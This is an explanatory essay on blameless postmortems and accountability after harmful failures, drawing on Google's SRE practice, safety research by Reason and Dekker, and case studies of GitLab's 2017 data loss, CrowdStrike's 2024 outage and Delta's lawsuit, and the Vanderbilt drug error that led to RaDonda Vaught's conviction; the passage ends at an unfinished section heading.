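# Blameless postmortems and accountability when AI systems cause harm

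## What a blameless postmortem is and what accountability requires

A blameless postmortem is a written review of a failure that explains how it happened and what will change, without punishing or faulting the people involved. Software companies write them after outages and data losses. The idea is older and comes largely from aviation and medicine, where safety researchers argued that disciplining the pilot or nurse who made the last mistake before an accident does little to prevent another. AI companies now write them to explain failures that have hurt people outside the company. Those people, and the regulators and courts that act for them, usually also want to know who will answer for the harm. People disagree about whether a blameless postmortem helps or hinders them, in large part because they mean different things by accountability.

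### The format

*Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in Google's 2016 handbook *Site Reliability Engineering*, lists the usual contents of a postmortem: what happened, the impact, the steps engineers took to fix it, the causes, and follow-up actions to prevent a recurrence. (Site reliability engineering, or SRE, is Google's name for the work of keeping large online services running.) Teams decide in advance which events call for a postmortem. Common triggers include downtime that users notice, any loss of data, and a problem that monitoring missed and a person had to find.

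The same handbook includes a completed example, Google's *Example Postmortem*, about an invented outage at a Shakespeare search engine. News of a lost sonnet brings a rush of visitors, who search for a word that appears in none of the known works. Each failed search leaks a little of a limited computing resource, and under the heavy traffic the servers crash one after another. The impact section lists 66 minutes of downtime and an estimated 1.21 billion lost queries, and a timeline records the response almost minute by minute. *Example Postmortem* attributes the outage to the traffic combined with the leak, a bug that had done too little damage on ordinary days for anyone to notice. Each of the nine action items, from fixing the leak to rehearsing this type of failure, has a named owner.

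The timeline in the sample postmortem names two engineers, jennifer and docbrown, who decided at 15:21 to add capacity. Thirteen minutes later, someone found that the calculation was off by roughly a factor of ten. The postmortem records the error without commenting on whoever made it. *The Blameless Postmortem*, a guide from PagerDuty, which sells incident-alert software, goes further and recommends referring to an unspecified responder instead of naming the person, on the grounds that anyone could have made the same mistake.

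In an invented example, a blaming postmortem might read, "Priya took the payment service down for forty minutes because she carelessly released a change without running the tests." A blameless version might read, "The payment service went down for forty minutes after an engineer released a change without running the tests, which had been failing at random for two weeks and which the on-call guide allowed engineers to skip for urgent fixes." The first version leaves the company with little to do except correct Priya. The second also reports the skipped tests, but it identifies broken tests and a bad rule that would have caused problems for the next engineer too. However, it omits who let the tests stay broken for two weeks and whether a manager had decided that the repair could wait.

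Google has published a real example of the same contrast. In a later chapter, also called *Postmortem Culture*, its engineers describe retrying a failed procedure to retire one rack of servers. On the second run, a list of machines came back empty, the software treated the empty list as "no filter", and within minutes it erased the disks of every machine of that type worldwide. The chapter sets a deliberately bad postmortem beside a good one. The bad one holds a single engineer responsible, uses the phrase "careless ignorance" and proposes to make people less error-prone. The good one proposes, among other things, that no single operation should be able to reach so many servers. A similar failure three years later did far less damage, which Google credits to the changes made after the first. This is a single case, reported by the company itself, but it shows that action items are meant to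 limit the harm from later failures.

### From cockpits to software

In a 1947 study, Paul Fitts and his colleague Jones examined the errors that pilots made in military aircraft. Pilots were confusing the flap handle with the landing gear handle because the two looked and felt alike and were in the same place. Dekker's *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?* treats this work as the groundwork for his field. Fitts and Jones started their investigation from "pilot error", which others had treated as the finding.

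The psychologist James Reason gave the idea its best-known form in *Human error* (Reason, 2000). He contrasted a "person approach", which attributes accidents to forgetful, careless or reckless individuals, with a "system approach", in which investigators expect people to err and examine why the safeguards failed to contain the errors. He compared an organisation's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and harm follows when the holes briefly line up. Some holes are mistakes by front-line staff. Others, which he called latent conditions, result from decisions by designers, procedure writers and senior managers, and can go unnoticed for years. Any review that looks for both kinds of cause is a systems-focused review, and a blameless postmortem is one type.

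Sidney Dekker, a researcher in aviation safety, argued more strongly against punishment. One of his examples is the 1996 crash of ValuJet flight 592, which killed 110 people after oxygen generators caught fire in the hold. Maintenance workers had loaded the generators without protective caps. Prosecutors brought charges, and the editor of an aviation magazine approved, writing that people needed some fear of prosecution to do their jobs correctly. Dekker drew on reporting from inside the Miami hangar, which showed that the instructions required mechanics to tell "expired" generators from "expended" ones and to fit caps that nobody there had. He concluded that punishing and learning are mutually exclusive. The ValuJet case does not support so broad a conclusion, since it shows only that these particular workers were poor targets for punishment.

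Blameless postmortems reached software in May 2012, when the engineer John Allspaw published an essay (reposted in 2013) on how his employer, the online marketplace Etsy, handled mistakes. He argued that to understand an outage, a company needs the engineers closest to it to explain what they did and when, what effects they saw, and what they had expected and assumed. Only they know most of this, and an engineer who expects a reprimand has good reason to keep it vague. Managers then lose touch with how people really do the work, the underlying faults remain, and another failure becomes more likely. In 2016, Google's handbook spread the practice well beyond Etsy. Lunney, Lueder and Beyer (2017), in *Postmortem Action Items*, note that it urged other organisations to adopt a similar culture.

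An example from medicine shows how silence can leave a danger in place. Dekker (2008), in *Just culture*, describes an anaesthetist who reached into a drawer for the drug that reverses paralysis but picked up the paralysing drug, which lay beside it with the same yellow label and yellow cap. This was a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. When he told his colleagues, he learned that the same thing had happened to them and that none of them had spoken up. Dekker does not show that fear kept them quiet, and a separate body of evidence addresses how far protection from punishment increases reporting.

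### Hindsight

Blameless reviewers also hold back judgement because people judge past errors badly. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was, once it is known. It is among the better-established findings in psychology. *Complexity in simulation-based education*, a paper on simulation training, cites a review that counted more than 800 published articles on it. The failing tests look like an obvious warning to the person writing up Priya's release, but to Priya they may have looked like the same false alarm she had seen every day for two weeks. PagerDuty advises starting the timeline before the incident and working forward, so that reviewers learn each fact in the order the engineer did.

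A related distortion, outcome bias, makes people judge the same act more harshly when it ends badly. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) gave 212 people accounts of three invented hospital incidents, along with the findings of an investigation, and varied only the patient's outcome. When the patient died rather than suffering little or no harm, average ratings of staff responsibility rose from 2.99 to 3.25 on a five-point scale, and the number of punitive recommendations participants chose rose from 42 to 67. These shifts are modest and the sample was recruited through social media, although the 41 patient-safety experts in it showed the same pattern, more weakly. Participants also rated the incidents as highly avoidable, at about 4 out of 5, whatever happened to the patient. Hindsight may explain that, but the experiment cannot show it, because every participant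 knew that something had gone wrong.

To counter such biases, Google's handbook requires postmortem writers to assume that everyone involved meant well and did the right thing with the information they had. In *What if everybody did everything right?*, the software engineer Lorin Hochstein (2024) similarly suggests explaining an incident on the premise that every person made the best decision available, which forces reviewers to ask what people knew and what constraints they worked under. He acknowledges that this is a perspective that no experiment could confirm or refute. It is useful, but a review that assumes everyone's good faith cannot later serve as evidence of it.

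### "No blame" and just culture

Most safety specialists recommend a just culture, a policy that punishes reckless or deliberate wrongdoing but not honest error. Few want a strict no-blame rule, which would protect even an engineer who wiped a database out of spite. Dekker quotes a definition from Eurocontrol, the European air navigation body, under which a just culture protects front-line staff for actions that fit their experience and training, but not for gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Gross negligence is a legal term for conduct far below reasonable care, while recklessness means consciously taking an unjustified risk. According to an article on SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, it is a mistake to equate just culture with "no blame".

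Software writers tend to treat the two as the same thing. Allspaw uses both terms, and in his essay he promises that Etsy does not punish people for making mistakes. He also mentions a line between appropriate and inappropriate behaviour, which front-line engineers help to draw, but he does not say what happens to someone who crosses it. *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?*, a practitioner's article in the newsletter The Friday Deploy, shows how similar the cases can be. An engineer who overrides three warnings before a destructive command has probably shown poor judgement, but the fault lies mostly elsewhere if every example in the company's own documentation includes the option that switches the warnings off. The same article describes teams that misunderstand blamelessness and refuse to discuss what a colleague did, so they never find the cause. Reviewers have decision trees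 for separating culpable acts from honest ones, but Dekker objects that someone still has to decide what counts as reasonable, and that who decides matters more than how the test is worded.

### Four parts of accountability, at two levels

Accountability covers at least four separate things: giving a truthful account, bearing consequences, compensating those harmed, and preventing a repeat. In everyday speech, it often just means punishment. An organisation can do well on one and badly on another. For instance, Google says in its later chapter that giving every action item an owner "results in accountability". This makes someone accountable for finishing a repair, which is part of prevention, but it doesn't affect whether anyone compensates the users.

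In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wrote about public bodies in the European Union, but he allows the actor to be a person or an organisation, and his definition can be applied to companies fairly easily. By his standard, publishing an honest account is not enough if the organisation is free to withhold it, addresses it to nobody in particular and does not have to answer questions about it.

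Arguments about blameless postmortems often confuse an employee's accountability to the company with the company's accountability to people outside it.

| Part of accountability | Employee to company | Company to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful account | Telling reviewers what one did, saw and assumed | Telling those harmed, regulators or a court what happened, including what managers decided |
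| Consequences | Reprimand, demotion, dismissal | Fines, lost permits, court judgments, lost business |
| Compensation | Seldom falls on the employee | Payment, care or repair for those harmed |
| Preventing a repeat | Helping to design and finish the fixes | Changing the product in a way that outsiders can check |

Etsy promises only not to reprimand or dismiss the employee, in exchange for a fuller account and better repairs. Nothing in the reasoning implies that customers or a regulator should forgive the company. A firm could shield its engineer completely and still compensate everyone it harmed, or it could dismiss the engineer and tell the public nothing. Reason saw the appeal of the second option, writing that separating a person's unsafe act from any institutional responsibility is "clearly in the interests of managers". *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) raises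 the same concern about AI, where rules requiring human oversight can leave front-line operators taking the blame for failures they barely control.

Much of the discussion concerns the accountability of employees. In an interview published by AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, the interviewee says that Americans typically treat just culture as a way of holding employees accountable without cutting off the flow of safety information. A problem arises when a company publishes a document written for that purpose as its answer to the public. Because this disclosure is voluntary, the company chooses the facts, and readers have no power to question it. Disclosure compelled by a subpoena, a reporting law, an inspection or a court case comes much closer to what Bovens means by accountability.

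### The dispute

Defenders of blameless review hold that it reveals what happened, and that every other part of accountability depends on knowing this. A company cannot fix a fault, or compensate people for it, until it has found it. Dekker argues that blame can make people less accountable in the literal sense, because they give fewer accounts of what they did. He distinguishes backward-looking accountability, which seeks to punish someone for an act, from forward-looking accountability, which asks what should change and who must change it. Allspaw reports that engineers who feel safe become eager to help prevent the same error elsewhere, and he regards them as "on the hook" for doing so.

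Critics see a different danger, that an organisation can describe serious harm as if nobody had decided anything. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability in computing in 1996, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, applies them to machine learning. The first is that so many people contribute to a system that responsibility for the result is hard to place. The others are that developers treat bugs as a fact of nature, people blame the computer as if it had made a choice, and companies own software while disclaiming liability for what it does. Nissenbaum feared a society in which no one answers for harm. The 2022 paper does not discuss postmortems, but a blameless one can reproduce the first three barriers, even if everyone involved is honest, by listing a dozen contributing causes in sentences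 with no human subject.

A defender can fairly reply that such a document is a poor systems-focused review. Reason's latent conditions come from decisions, many of them made by senior people, and a reviewer who follows the causes far enough should arrive at the manager who postponed the repair of Priya's tests. But the format does not require the reviewer to go that far, and in a company's own review, the people who can stop the inquiry may be the ones whose decisions it would examine next. People outside the organisation may also never learn what was said candidly inside it. Many safety systems rely on reports that the law keeps out of court, disciplinary action or public view. Dekker, who favours protecting people who report errors, concedes that the same protection can shut out patients and families who have every right to know what happened.

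## Software outages: GitLab's deleted database and CrowdStrike's faulty update

GitLab runs a website where programmers store code and track their work on it. Late on 31 January 2017, one of its engineers deleted most of the site's main database by mistake. GitLab published its full account, *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), ten days later.

### How GitLab lost its data

GitLab kept its database on two servers, a primary that served users and a secondary on standby. That evening the load on the primary rose sharply, partly because of spammers and partly because an automated job was deleting a GitLab employee's account. A troll had reported the employee for abuse, and staff had missed the mistake. The secondary fell so far behind that engineers had to empty it and copy everything across again, but the copying tool hung without an error message. It still hung after they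 changed some settings and restarted the primary.

At about 23:30 UTC, one engineer suspected that files left over from the earlier attempts were in the way, so he deleted the database directory again, but he was working on the primary. He noticed within a second or two and stopped the command, but only about 4.5 of roughly 300 gigabytes remained, according to the first incident report, which GitLab (2017) published the next day. A colleague who had been away that night later explained that the copying tool normally waits without showing any output. Neither GitLab's operating instructions nor the tool's manual made this clear.

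GitLab had several ways to recover lost data, and almost all of them failed:

- The secondary server was useless because the engineers had already emptied it.
- A daily job was supposed to upload a backup to Amazon's storage service, but the storage was empty. The job ran a version of the backup program that was too old for the database, so it stopped with an error. It sent warnings by email, which the receiving mail server rejected because they lacked the right authentication.
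- GitLab's cloud provider, Microsoft Azure, offered snapshots of whole disks. GitLab had not turned these on for its database servers because it assumed that the other backups were enough.
- An automatic daily snapshot existed to supply a test system with realistic data, and the latest one was almost 24 hours old.

An engineer happened to have taken an extra snapshot by hand about six hours earlier, for an unrelated test, and GitLab restored the site from that. Copying it back took around 18 hours because the test system ran on slow disks, which GitLab had chosen to save money. Users permanently lost whatever they had added to the database after 17:20. GitLab estimated the loss at 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The code was on other servers and survived, so GitLab was able to rebuild bare versions of the lost projects.

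The postmortem refers to the person who deleted the database as "an engineer" and the person who took the extra snapshot as "one of the engineers". The earlier incident report calls both "team-member-1". They were the same man, so the anonymous wording hid his credit as well as his mistake. GitLab had not planned to keep him anonymous. During the recovery, its staff worked from a public Google document, in which the engineer had put his own name, and streamed the repair on YouTube to as many as 5,000 viewers. He did not mind people seeing his name, but GitLab said it would remove names in future because other engineers might feel differently.

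### What GitLab changed

GitLab used the "five whys", a simple form of root cause analysis, which is a structured method for tracing a failure to its underlying causes and choosing corrective actions. Reviewers ask why the failure happened, then ask why again of each answer. One chain of questions led from the slow recovery to the missing backup, and ended with why nobody had tested the backups regularly. GitLab answered that "there was no ownership", so testing them was nobody's job. It did not ask who should have assigned that job, which would probably have led to a senior manager. However, the chief executive did apologise personally in the postmortem.

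The postmortem lists 15 follow-up tasks, including hourly snapshots, automated tests of whether backups can be restored, and a clearer on-screen label showing engineers which server they are using. The last task is "Assign an owner for data durability". The published list gives no owner or deadline for any of the 15, although most have a ticket number and one ticket tracks the rest. GitLab had already started the hourly snapshots and opened a public web page showing the state of its backups. It noted that the latest backups on that page were three days old and explained why.

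The blameless format suited this failure. The engineer made an honest slip that no just-culture policy would punish. GitLab lost a few hours of data and a day of service, and it could repair most of the damage. The postmortem's readers were mostly customers who had the technical knowledge to judge the explanation and could take their code elsewhere if it did not satisfy them. Publishing quickly also brought in outside help. In EnterpriseDB's *Dataloss at GitLab* (2017), posted the day after the deletion, a developer of the database software thanked GitLab for going public and described a recently fixed bug that might have contributed. GitLab apologized but offered no payment, which may be reasonable for lost comments but less so for a customer who lost an afternoon's work.

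### CrowdStrike's faulty update

CrowdStrike's Falcon security software runs partly in the core of the Windows operating system, where a single error can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024, the company sent out a routine update that crashed computers around the world. The usual estimate is about 8.5 million computers, though Delta Air Lines claimed more in a lawsuit reported by CNN (2024). The outage hit banks and hospitals, and Delta alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, according to ABC News' *Delta sues cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike over tech outage that canceled flights*.

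CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), published on 6 August, explains the technical fault clearly. In February, CrowdStrike had introduced a new type of detection rule that was defined with 21 inputs, but the code on customers' machines supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm for five months because every rule of this type, in testing and in use, accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never tried to read it. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a rule that required a specific value for that input. The software tried to read the missing input, accessed invalid memory and crashed Windows. A program that checks new rules before release had passed this one because it was also written to expect 21 inputs.

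CrowdStrike gives six findings and at least one fix for each. Four of the nine fixes have dates, whereas GitLab gave no dates for its fixes. On 25 July, CrowdStrike added a check against reading past the end of the list, and it promised an improved rule checker by 19 August. It also hired two outside firms to review its code and said that an independent review of its quality process, from development to release, was under way.

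The analysis contains much less about people. CrowdStrike does not say how many computers crashed, mention hospitals or airlines, or describe any decision by a manager or team. Its apology is in a separate two-page document, the *Executive Summary* (2024). The most important gap is in the sixth finding, which reads in full, "Each Template Instance should be deployed in a staged rollout." (A template instance is one of the detection rules.) In a staged rollout, a company sends an update to a small group of machines first and widens the release only if they keep working. If CrowdStrike had done this, the update would probably have crashed only a small fraction of the computers. But this recommendation does not explain why CrowdStrike had sent these updates to everyone at once. Elsewhere, CrowdStrike writes that such updates let it respond to new threats quickly and that they are configuration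 data, not code. Someone may have decided for those reasons that staging was too slow or unnecessary, but CrowdStrike does not say so.

CrowdStrike had a reason to be cautious about what it wrote. Investors had sued on 30 July and airline passengers on 5 August, the day before the analysis came out. There is no evidence that the lawsuits affected the analysis, but a court deciding whether a company was grossly negligent would want to know why it had skipped an ordinary precaution and whether anyone had warned against doing so.

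### Delta's lawsuit

Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court on 25 October 2024, claiming losses of more than $500 million, and used CrowdStrike's public statements in its complaint. Delta Air Lines (2024) wrote that CrowdStrike had "conceded" that it released the update without staging and without "even the most basic tests". The point about staging matches the sixth finding of CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, but the claim about testing goes well beyond that analysis, which describes manual tests, automated tests and a stress test that all missed the fault. Delta also quoted CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, who had accepted a "Most Epic Fail" award at a hacking conference that August. He told the audience that people should own up when they get something "horribly wrong", as he said CrowdStrike had.

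On 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed much of the case to go ahead. Delta can pursue its claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, and a narrowed fraud claim about an unauthorised "back door" into its computers, according to KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*. The judge dismissed other allegations of intentional misrepresentation or fraud by omission, as ITPro's *CrowdStrike prepares for battle as Delta given go-ahead for outage lawsuit* reported, and Delta had already withdrawn two claims, according to ch-aviation. She cited Sentonas's "horribly wrong" remark when she allowed the gross negligence claim. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim, so the ruling is not a finding that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent.

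A company's lawyers could conclude from this that executives should say less after a failure. But the candour may not have harmed CrowdStrike much, since computers crashed everywhere at once and Delta could have worked out from that that the update wasn't staged. The remark the judge picked up also came from an awards ceremony, where a company can stay quiet without making its technical account less useful.

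CrowdStrike expects any damages to be capped in the single-digit millions, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage*. The amount may therefore depend largely on the gross negligence claim, because courts are often unwilling to let a contract limit liability for gross negligence. CrowdStrike and Microsoft have also criticised Delta for how it handled the outage and for refusing their help, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

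The case had not reached trial by June 2026, when CrowdStrike (2026) wrote in a quarterly report that "discovery is ongoing". In discovery, each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. This could show why CrowdStrike did not release its updates in stages, although the public may not learn the reason unless it comes out in court.

Plaintiffs without a contract with CrowdStrike have done worse. The passengers sued for costs such as hotel rooms, replacement flights and missed work. A federal judge dismissed their suit in June 2025, ruling that the Airline Deregulation Act overrides such claims, according to Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage* (2025). An appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2026. The investors, who accused CrowdStrike of making misleading statements, lost in January 2026 and did not appeal, according to CrowdStrike's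 *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its annual report.

CrowdStrike has nevertheless paid for the failure. Its filings show about $196 million in expenses related to the incident by the end of April 2026, after insurance, including legal and professional fees. It also gave customers "commitment packages" and offered some of them settlements, which it describes as immaterial and fully covered by insurance. The root cause analysis contributed little to this accountability and was mainly useful for explaining the fault and preventing a repeat.

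### Unfinished fixes and missing consequences

Some engineers think blameless reviews have weakened accountability inside software companies too. Stay SaaSy's *Blameful Post-Mortems*, an essay on a blog about running software companies, argues that the industry copied a practice designed for very different conditions. Plane crashes and deaths in surgery are rare and terrible, the people involved may face criminal charges, and official bodies change the rules afterwards. Most software incidents are small and frequent, and the worst likely punishment is losing a job. No outside body makes sure the fixes happen, and teams give them medium priority and sometimes forget them. On this view, blameless reviews protect engineers from a danger they hardly face and remove the main pressure on them to improve.

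The essay proposes assigning primary fault for every incident to one person or team. If the failed task was nobody's job, the leader who left it that way is at fault. Being at fault need not bring a penalty, but someone who breaks a release freeze to get a better performance rating, and takes the service down for two days, should lose their job. The rule about leaders is a good one. Under it, GitLab would have asked which leader had left the backups without an owner, a question missing from its five whys.

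Insisting on a single culprit is harder to defend. GitLab's data loss required a mistaken deletion, an outdated program, rejected emails and an untested backup, and naming one team would have made it easier for the others to ignore their part. The essay's answer to the worry that blame makes people hide things is to fire anyone who does, which is weak because it works only if managers find out. Its argument based on small stakes also does not cover CrowdStrike, whose failure was as widespread as any in aviation but did not lead to the kind of official investigation that follows a crash.

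Defenders of blameless reviews reply that a company can hold people responsible for the fixes without blaming anyone for the mistake. Each fix gets an owner and a deadline, and someone checks that it is finished. At Google, senior engineers review each draft postmortem and check, among other things, whether the action plan is appropriate and the fixes have the right priority. Google also rewards good responses. One engineer released a change that, despite thorough testing, took down a critical service for four minutes. He reversed it immediately, and received two small bonuses from colleagues and applause from thousands of staff. Stay SaaSy would expect an engineer who caused three outages of about that length to lose their job.

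Neither side offers good evidence. Google credits its postmortem culture with reducing outages but gives no figures, and Stay SaaSy has none for how often teams forget their fixes. To settle the matter, researchers would need to know what share of promised fixes companies finish on time, and how often similar failures recur under each approach. One commenter on the essay preferred blameless reviews as long as leaders actually improve the process, but accepted that blame might be better where incidents usually lead to no improvements.

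Owners also need to face some consequence for missing deadlines, since an owner who can ignore a deadline indefinitely isn't very accountable. But a manager can penalise a missed deadline without discouraging honesty about the original error, because anyone can see that a ticket is unfinished, whereas an engineer may be the only person who knows why they typed a command.

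## A fatal drug error at Vanderbilt and the nurse's conviction

American prosecutors rarely charge a nurse or doctor over a medical error. One exception is RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, who injected a patient with a paralysing drug instead of a sedative in December 2017. Vaught admitted the mistake the same day, and a jury later convicted her of negligent homicide. Vanderbilt did not report the error to regulators, who learned of it months later from an anonymous tip.

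The fullest account is the *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018) from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs public health insurance for older Americans. It describes what inspectors found at the hospital and what Vanderbilt promised to change. The medical blog ZDoggMD reprinted many of the inspectors' interviews with staff.

### How the error happened

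Charlene Murphey, 75, had come to hospital with bleeding in the brain. By 26 December she was alert and improving, and staff took her to radiology for a scan. She was claustrophobic and asked for something to calm her. A doctor ordered the sedative Versed at 2:47 p.m., and the pharmacy approved the order two minutes later. Radiology's nurses declined to give it because someone would have to monitor her afterwards. According to a technician, Murphey's nurse then said that Murphey did not need monitoring and offered to send a colleague, Vaught.

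Vaught went to an electronic cabinet that dispenses drugs. She typed "VE" for Versed, but the cabinet listed drugs by their generic names, and Versed's is midazolam. When she could not find it, she used the override, which lets nurses take drugs that a pharmacist has not approved for the patient. While talking to a new colleague who was shadowing her, she typed "VE" again and chose the first drug on the list, vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including the ones people need to breathe.

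Vaught then missed several signs that she had the wrong drug. A red box on the screen warned that overrides were for urgent orders. Vecuronium comes as a powder that nurses must mix with liquid, but Versed comes only as a liquid. According to PSQH's *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider*, a safety analysis of the case, Vaught noticed the powder and turned the vial over to read the mixing instructions, but never read the name on the front. The vial's red cap was labeled "WARNING: PARALYZING AGENT". She put the vial in a bag, wrote "Versed" on it, gave Murphey the injection and left.

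Leaving Murphey was a separate mistake, because Versed can also slow a patient's breathing. Technicians could see her on a camera, but not clearly enough to tell whether her chest was moving. A porter eventually found her unresponsive. Staff called an emergency team at 3:29, half an hour after Vaught took the drug from the cabinet. The team restarted Murphey's heart, but doctors concluded she was unlikely to recover from the brain damage. They took her off the ventilator that night, and she died at 1:07 a.m.

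### Conditions at the hospital

Vaught told the state nursing board that nurses at Vanderbilt used overrides every day, even for bags of fluid, and that Murphey's care alone had required at least 20 in three days. She said that an upgrade to the hospital's records system was causing long delays at the cabinets, and that Vanderbilt had told nurses to use overrides to get around them. KFF Health News' *In Nurse's Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears 'Heavy' Responsibility for Patient Death* reported that a former Vanderbilt nurse called by the prosecution confirmed the delays at Vaught's trial and testified that nurses could use overrides to avoid them. Vanderbilt has neither confirmed nor denied this.

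This helps explain why an override did not seem dangerous to Vaught, but less so why she needed one that afternoon. The pharmacy had approved the sedative ten minutes earlier, so she could probably have found it by typing the first letters of "midazolam".

The inspectors found other weaknesses. Vanderbilt classed vecuronium as a high-alert drug. Its policy required a pharmacist to review such drugs before release unless a delay would harm the patient, but the cabinet released it on override. Radiology did not yet have bar-code scanning, which checks a drug against the patient's order. Hospital policy did not specify how, or how often, nurses should monitor patients after giving them a drug. Vaught was working as a "help-all" nurse, a role with no written job description, and had to ask for directions because she had never been to that part of radiology.

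Any of several changes could have prevented the death without requiring Vaught to be more careful. A working scanner would probably have caught the wrong drug, and a monitor would have shown that Murphey had stopped breathing. The cabinet's search function was also a danger at other hospitals. KFF Health News' *At US Hospitals, a Drug Mix-Up Is Just a Few Keystrokes Away* counted at least seven other incidents, between Vaught's arrest in 2019 and her trial in 2022, in which hospital staff searched a cabinet with three letters or fewer and gave, or nearly gave, the wrong drug. The manufacturer Omnicell added a five-letter search in 2020, but hospitals have to opt in. Its competitor BD made five letters standard in 2022.

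Inspectors classed Vaught's conduct as neglect, but they also found that Vanderbilt's failures had put all its patients in "immediate jeopardy" and that its quality programme had not thoroughly analysed the death and all its causes. A Vanderbilt working group had met in January 2018, and by March it had stopped nurses from taking vecuronium on override, though it left a similar drug, rocuronium, available for emergencies. The hospital did not add rules on monitoring until after the inspection. One official told inspectors that staff had checked the cabinet for a fault, but that in the end there were "so many things the nurse did". In a systems-focused review, staff would also have examined why there were so few safeguards to stop her.

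### What Vaught and Vanderbilt disclosed

A second nurse looked at the leftover vial and realised it was not Versed. When he told Vaught, she went to Murphey's room and told the doctor and nurse practitioner there that she had given vecuronium by mistake. She did not record the drug in Murphey's chart, and told inspectors that a manager had assured her the new computer system would log it automatically. She also spoke to the hospital's risk managers by phone. Vanderbilt fired her on 3 January, eight days after the error.

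At 6:36 p.m. on the day of the error, a doctor wrote in Murphey's notes that she might have received the wrong drug and that it had contributed to her collapse. After she died, another Vanderbilt doctor phoned the county medical examiner, who investigates unusual deaths. An official there later told inspectors that this doctor had attributed her death to bleeding in her brain and had described a possible medication error as "hearsay" that nobody had documented. The office therefore declined to investigate, and Murphey's death certificate recorded a natural death. The doctor who phoned could not remember whether they had mentioned the error.

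In WBIR's *Vanderbilt didn’t tell medical examiner about deadly medication error, feds say*, a hospital spokesman said that staff had reported the death within 40 minutes, in good faith, using the information they could confirm at the time. The doctor who phoned may not have known everything that colleagues knew. But Vanderbilt as an institution had little excuse, because Vaught had already said what she gave, the suspicion had been in Murphey's notes for more than six hours, and the hospital had months to correct the record.

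State law required the hospital to report neglect to the health department within seven business days, but it did not. Staff did tell Murphey's family early on about a medication error that had probably affected her breathing, according to the official who listed the nurse's failings. Vanderbilt later reached a settlement that barred the family from discussing her death publicly. Some hospitals have a policy of offering families an explanation and compensation, but this settlement also helped keep the error secret.

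The tip reached the state health department and the federal agency, and inspectors arrived unannounced on 31 October 2018. Within weeks, the agency threatened to stop Medicare payments to the hospital. Vanderbilt responded with a plan of correction, which the agency accepted on 29 November. Nurses would have to type "PARA" to find any paralysing drug on override, and the screen would warn them that the patient must be on a ventilator. The hospital also set rules for monitoring, defined the help-all role and required staff to complete training before starting a shift. Vanderbilt stated on the first page that the plan was not an admission that the inspectors' findings were true.

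The hospital made these changes eleven months after Murphey's death, under the threat of losing a major source of income. Vaught's candour had given it the information it needed to make most of them in January. Protecting staff who report errors would not have prevented this delay, because the people in charge already had the information.

### The trial

The state health department passed the case to the Tennessee Bureau of Investigation, and in February 2019 prosecutors charged Vaught with reckless homicide and abuse of an impaired adult. Health officials had previously closed her case without action, but they reopened it after the charges, and the nursing board revoked her licence in 2021.

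The prosecution's best argument was that Vaught had ignored one warning after another. Anyone might pick the wrong drug on a screen, but nurses read the label before an injection partly to catch such slips, and Vaught did not read it. She also continued despite the red box, the unexpected powder and the warning on the cap, and then left the patient alone. Prosecutors counted ten errors and treated the override as reckless. After the verdict, they said the case concerned one nurse's gross neglect and was not an indictment of nursing.

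However, recklessness requires taking a risk knowingly, and Vaught does not seem to have done that. She appears to have believed she was holding Versed, since she wrote that name on the bag. If the red box appeared at every override, nurses who saw it many times a day would have learned to ignore it. Her failure to act on the cap and the powder is harder to excuse, because they should have made her realize that something was wrong with this particular drug. Vaught told the nursing board that she had been complacent and distracted.

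The jury seems to have taken a similar view. On 25 March 2022 it acquitted Vaught of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide, a lesser offence that applies when someone fails to notice a serious risk they should have noticed. It also convicted her of gross neglect, a verdict that *Nurse Conviction for Medical Error Roils Patient Safety, Nursing Groups* links to her failure to monitor Murphey after the injection. Vaught's supporters saw the convictions as an attack on just culture, although just culture policies do not usually cover gross negligence.

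In May 2022 a judge sentenced Vaught to three years' probation and agreed that the court could clear her record if she completed the probation. She completed it in May 2025, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher.

Vanderbilt received no fine or other penalty. An agent from the Bureau of Investigation testified that she had looked only at Vaught's conduct, not the hospital's. She also read from her summary of a 2019 meeting at which health department officials had concluded that Vanderbilt bore "a heavy burden of responsibility" for the death. They had not disciplined the hospital because, according to a department lawyer, they could do so only for gross negligence. Without the trial, the public might never have learned of the officials' conclusion.

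Vaught now earns her living partly by describing the error to hospital staff and safety specialists. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Nurse convicted in patient's death turns fatal drug error into a cautionary tale* (2026) reports that she gave more than 20 talks in 2025, for $5,000 to $10,000 each. A Vanderbilt spokesman declined to tell the newspaper what the hospital had learned.

### Whether the conviction silenced others

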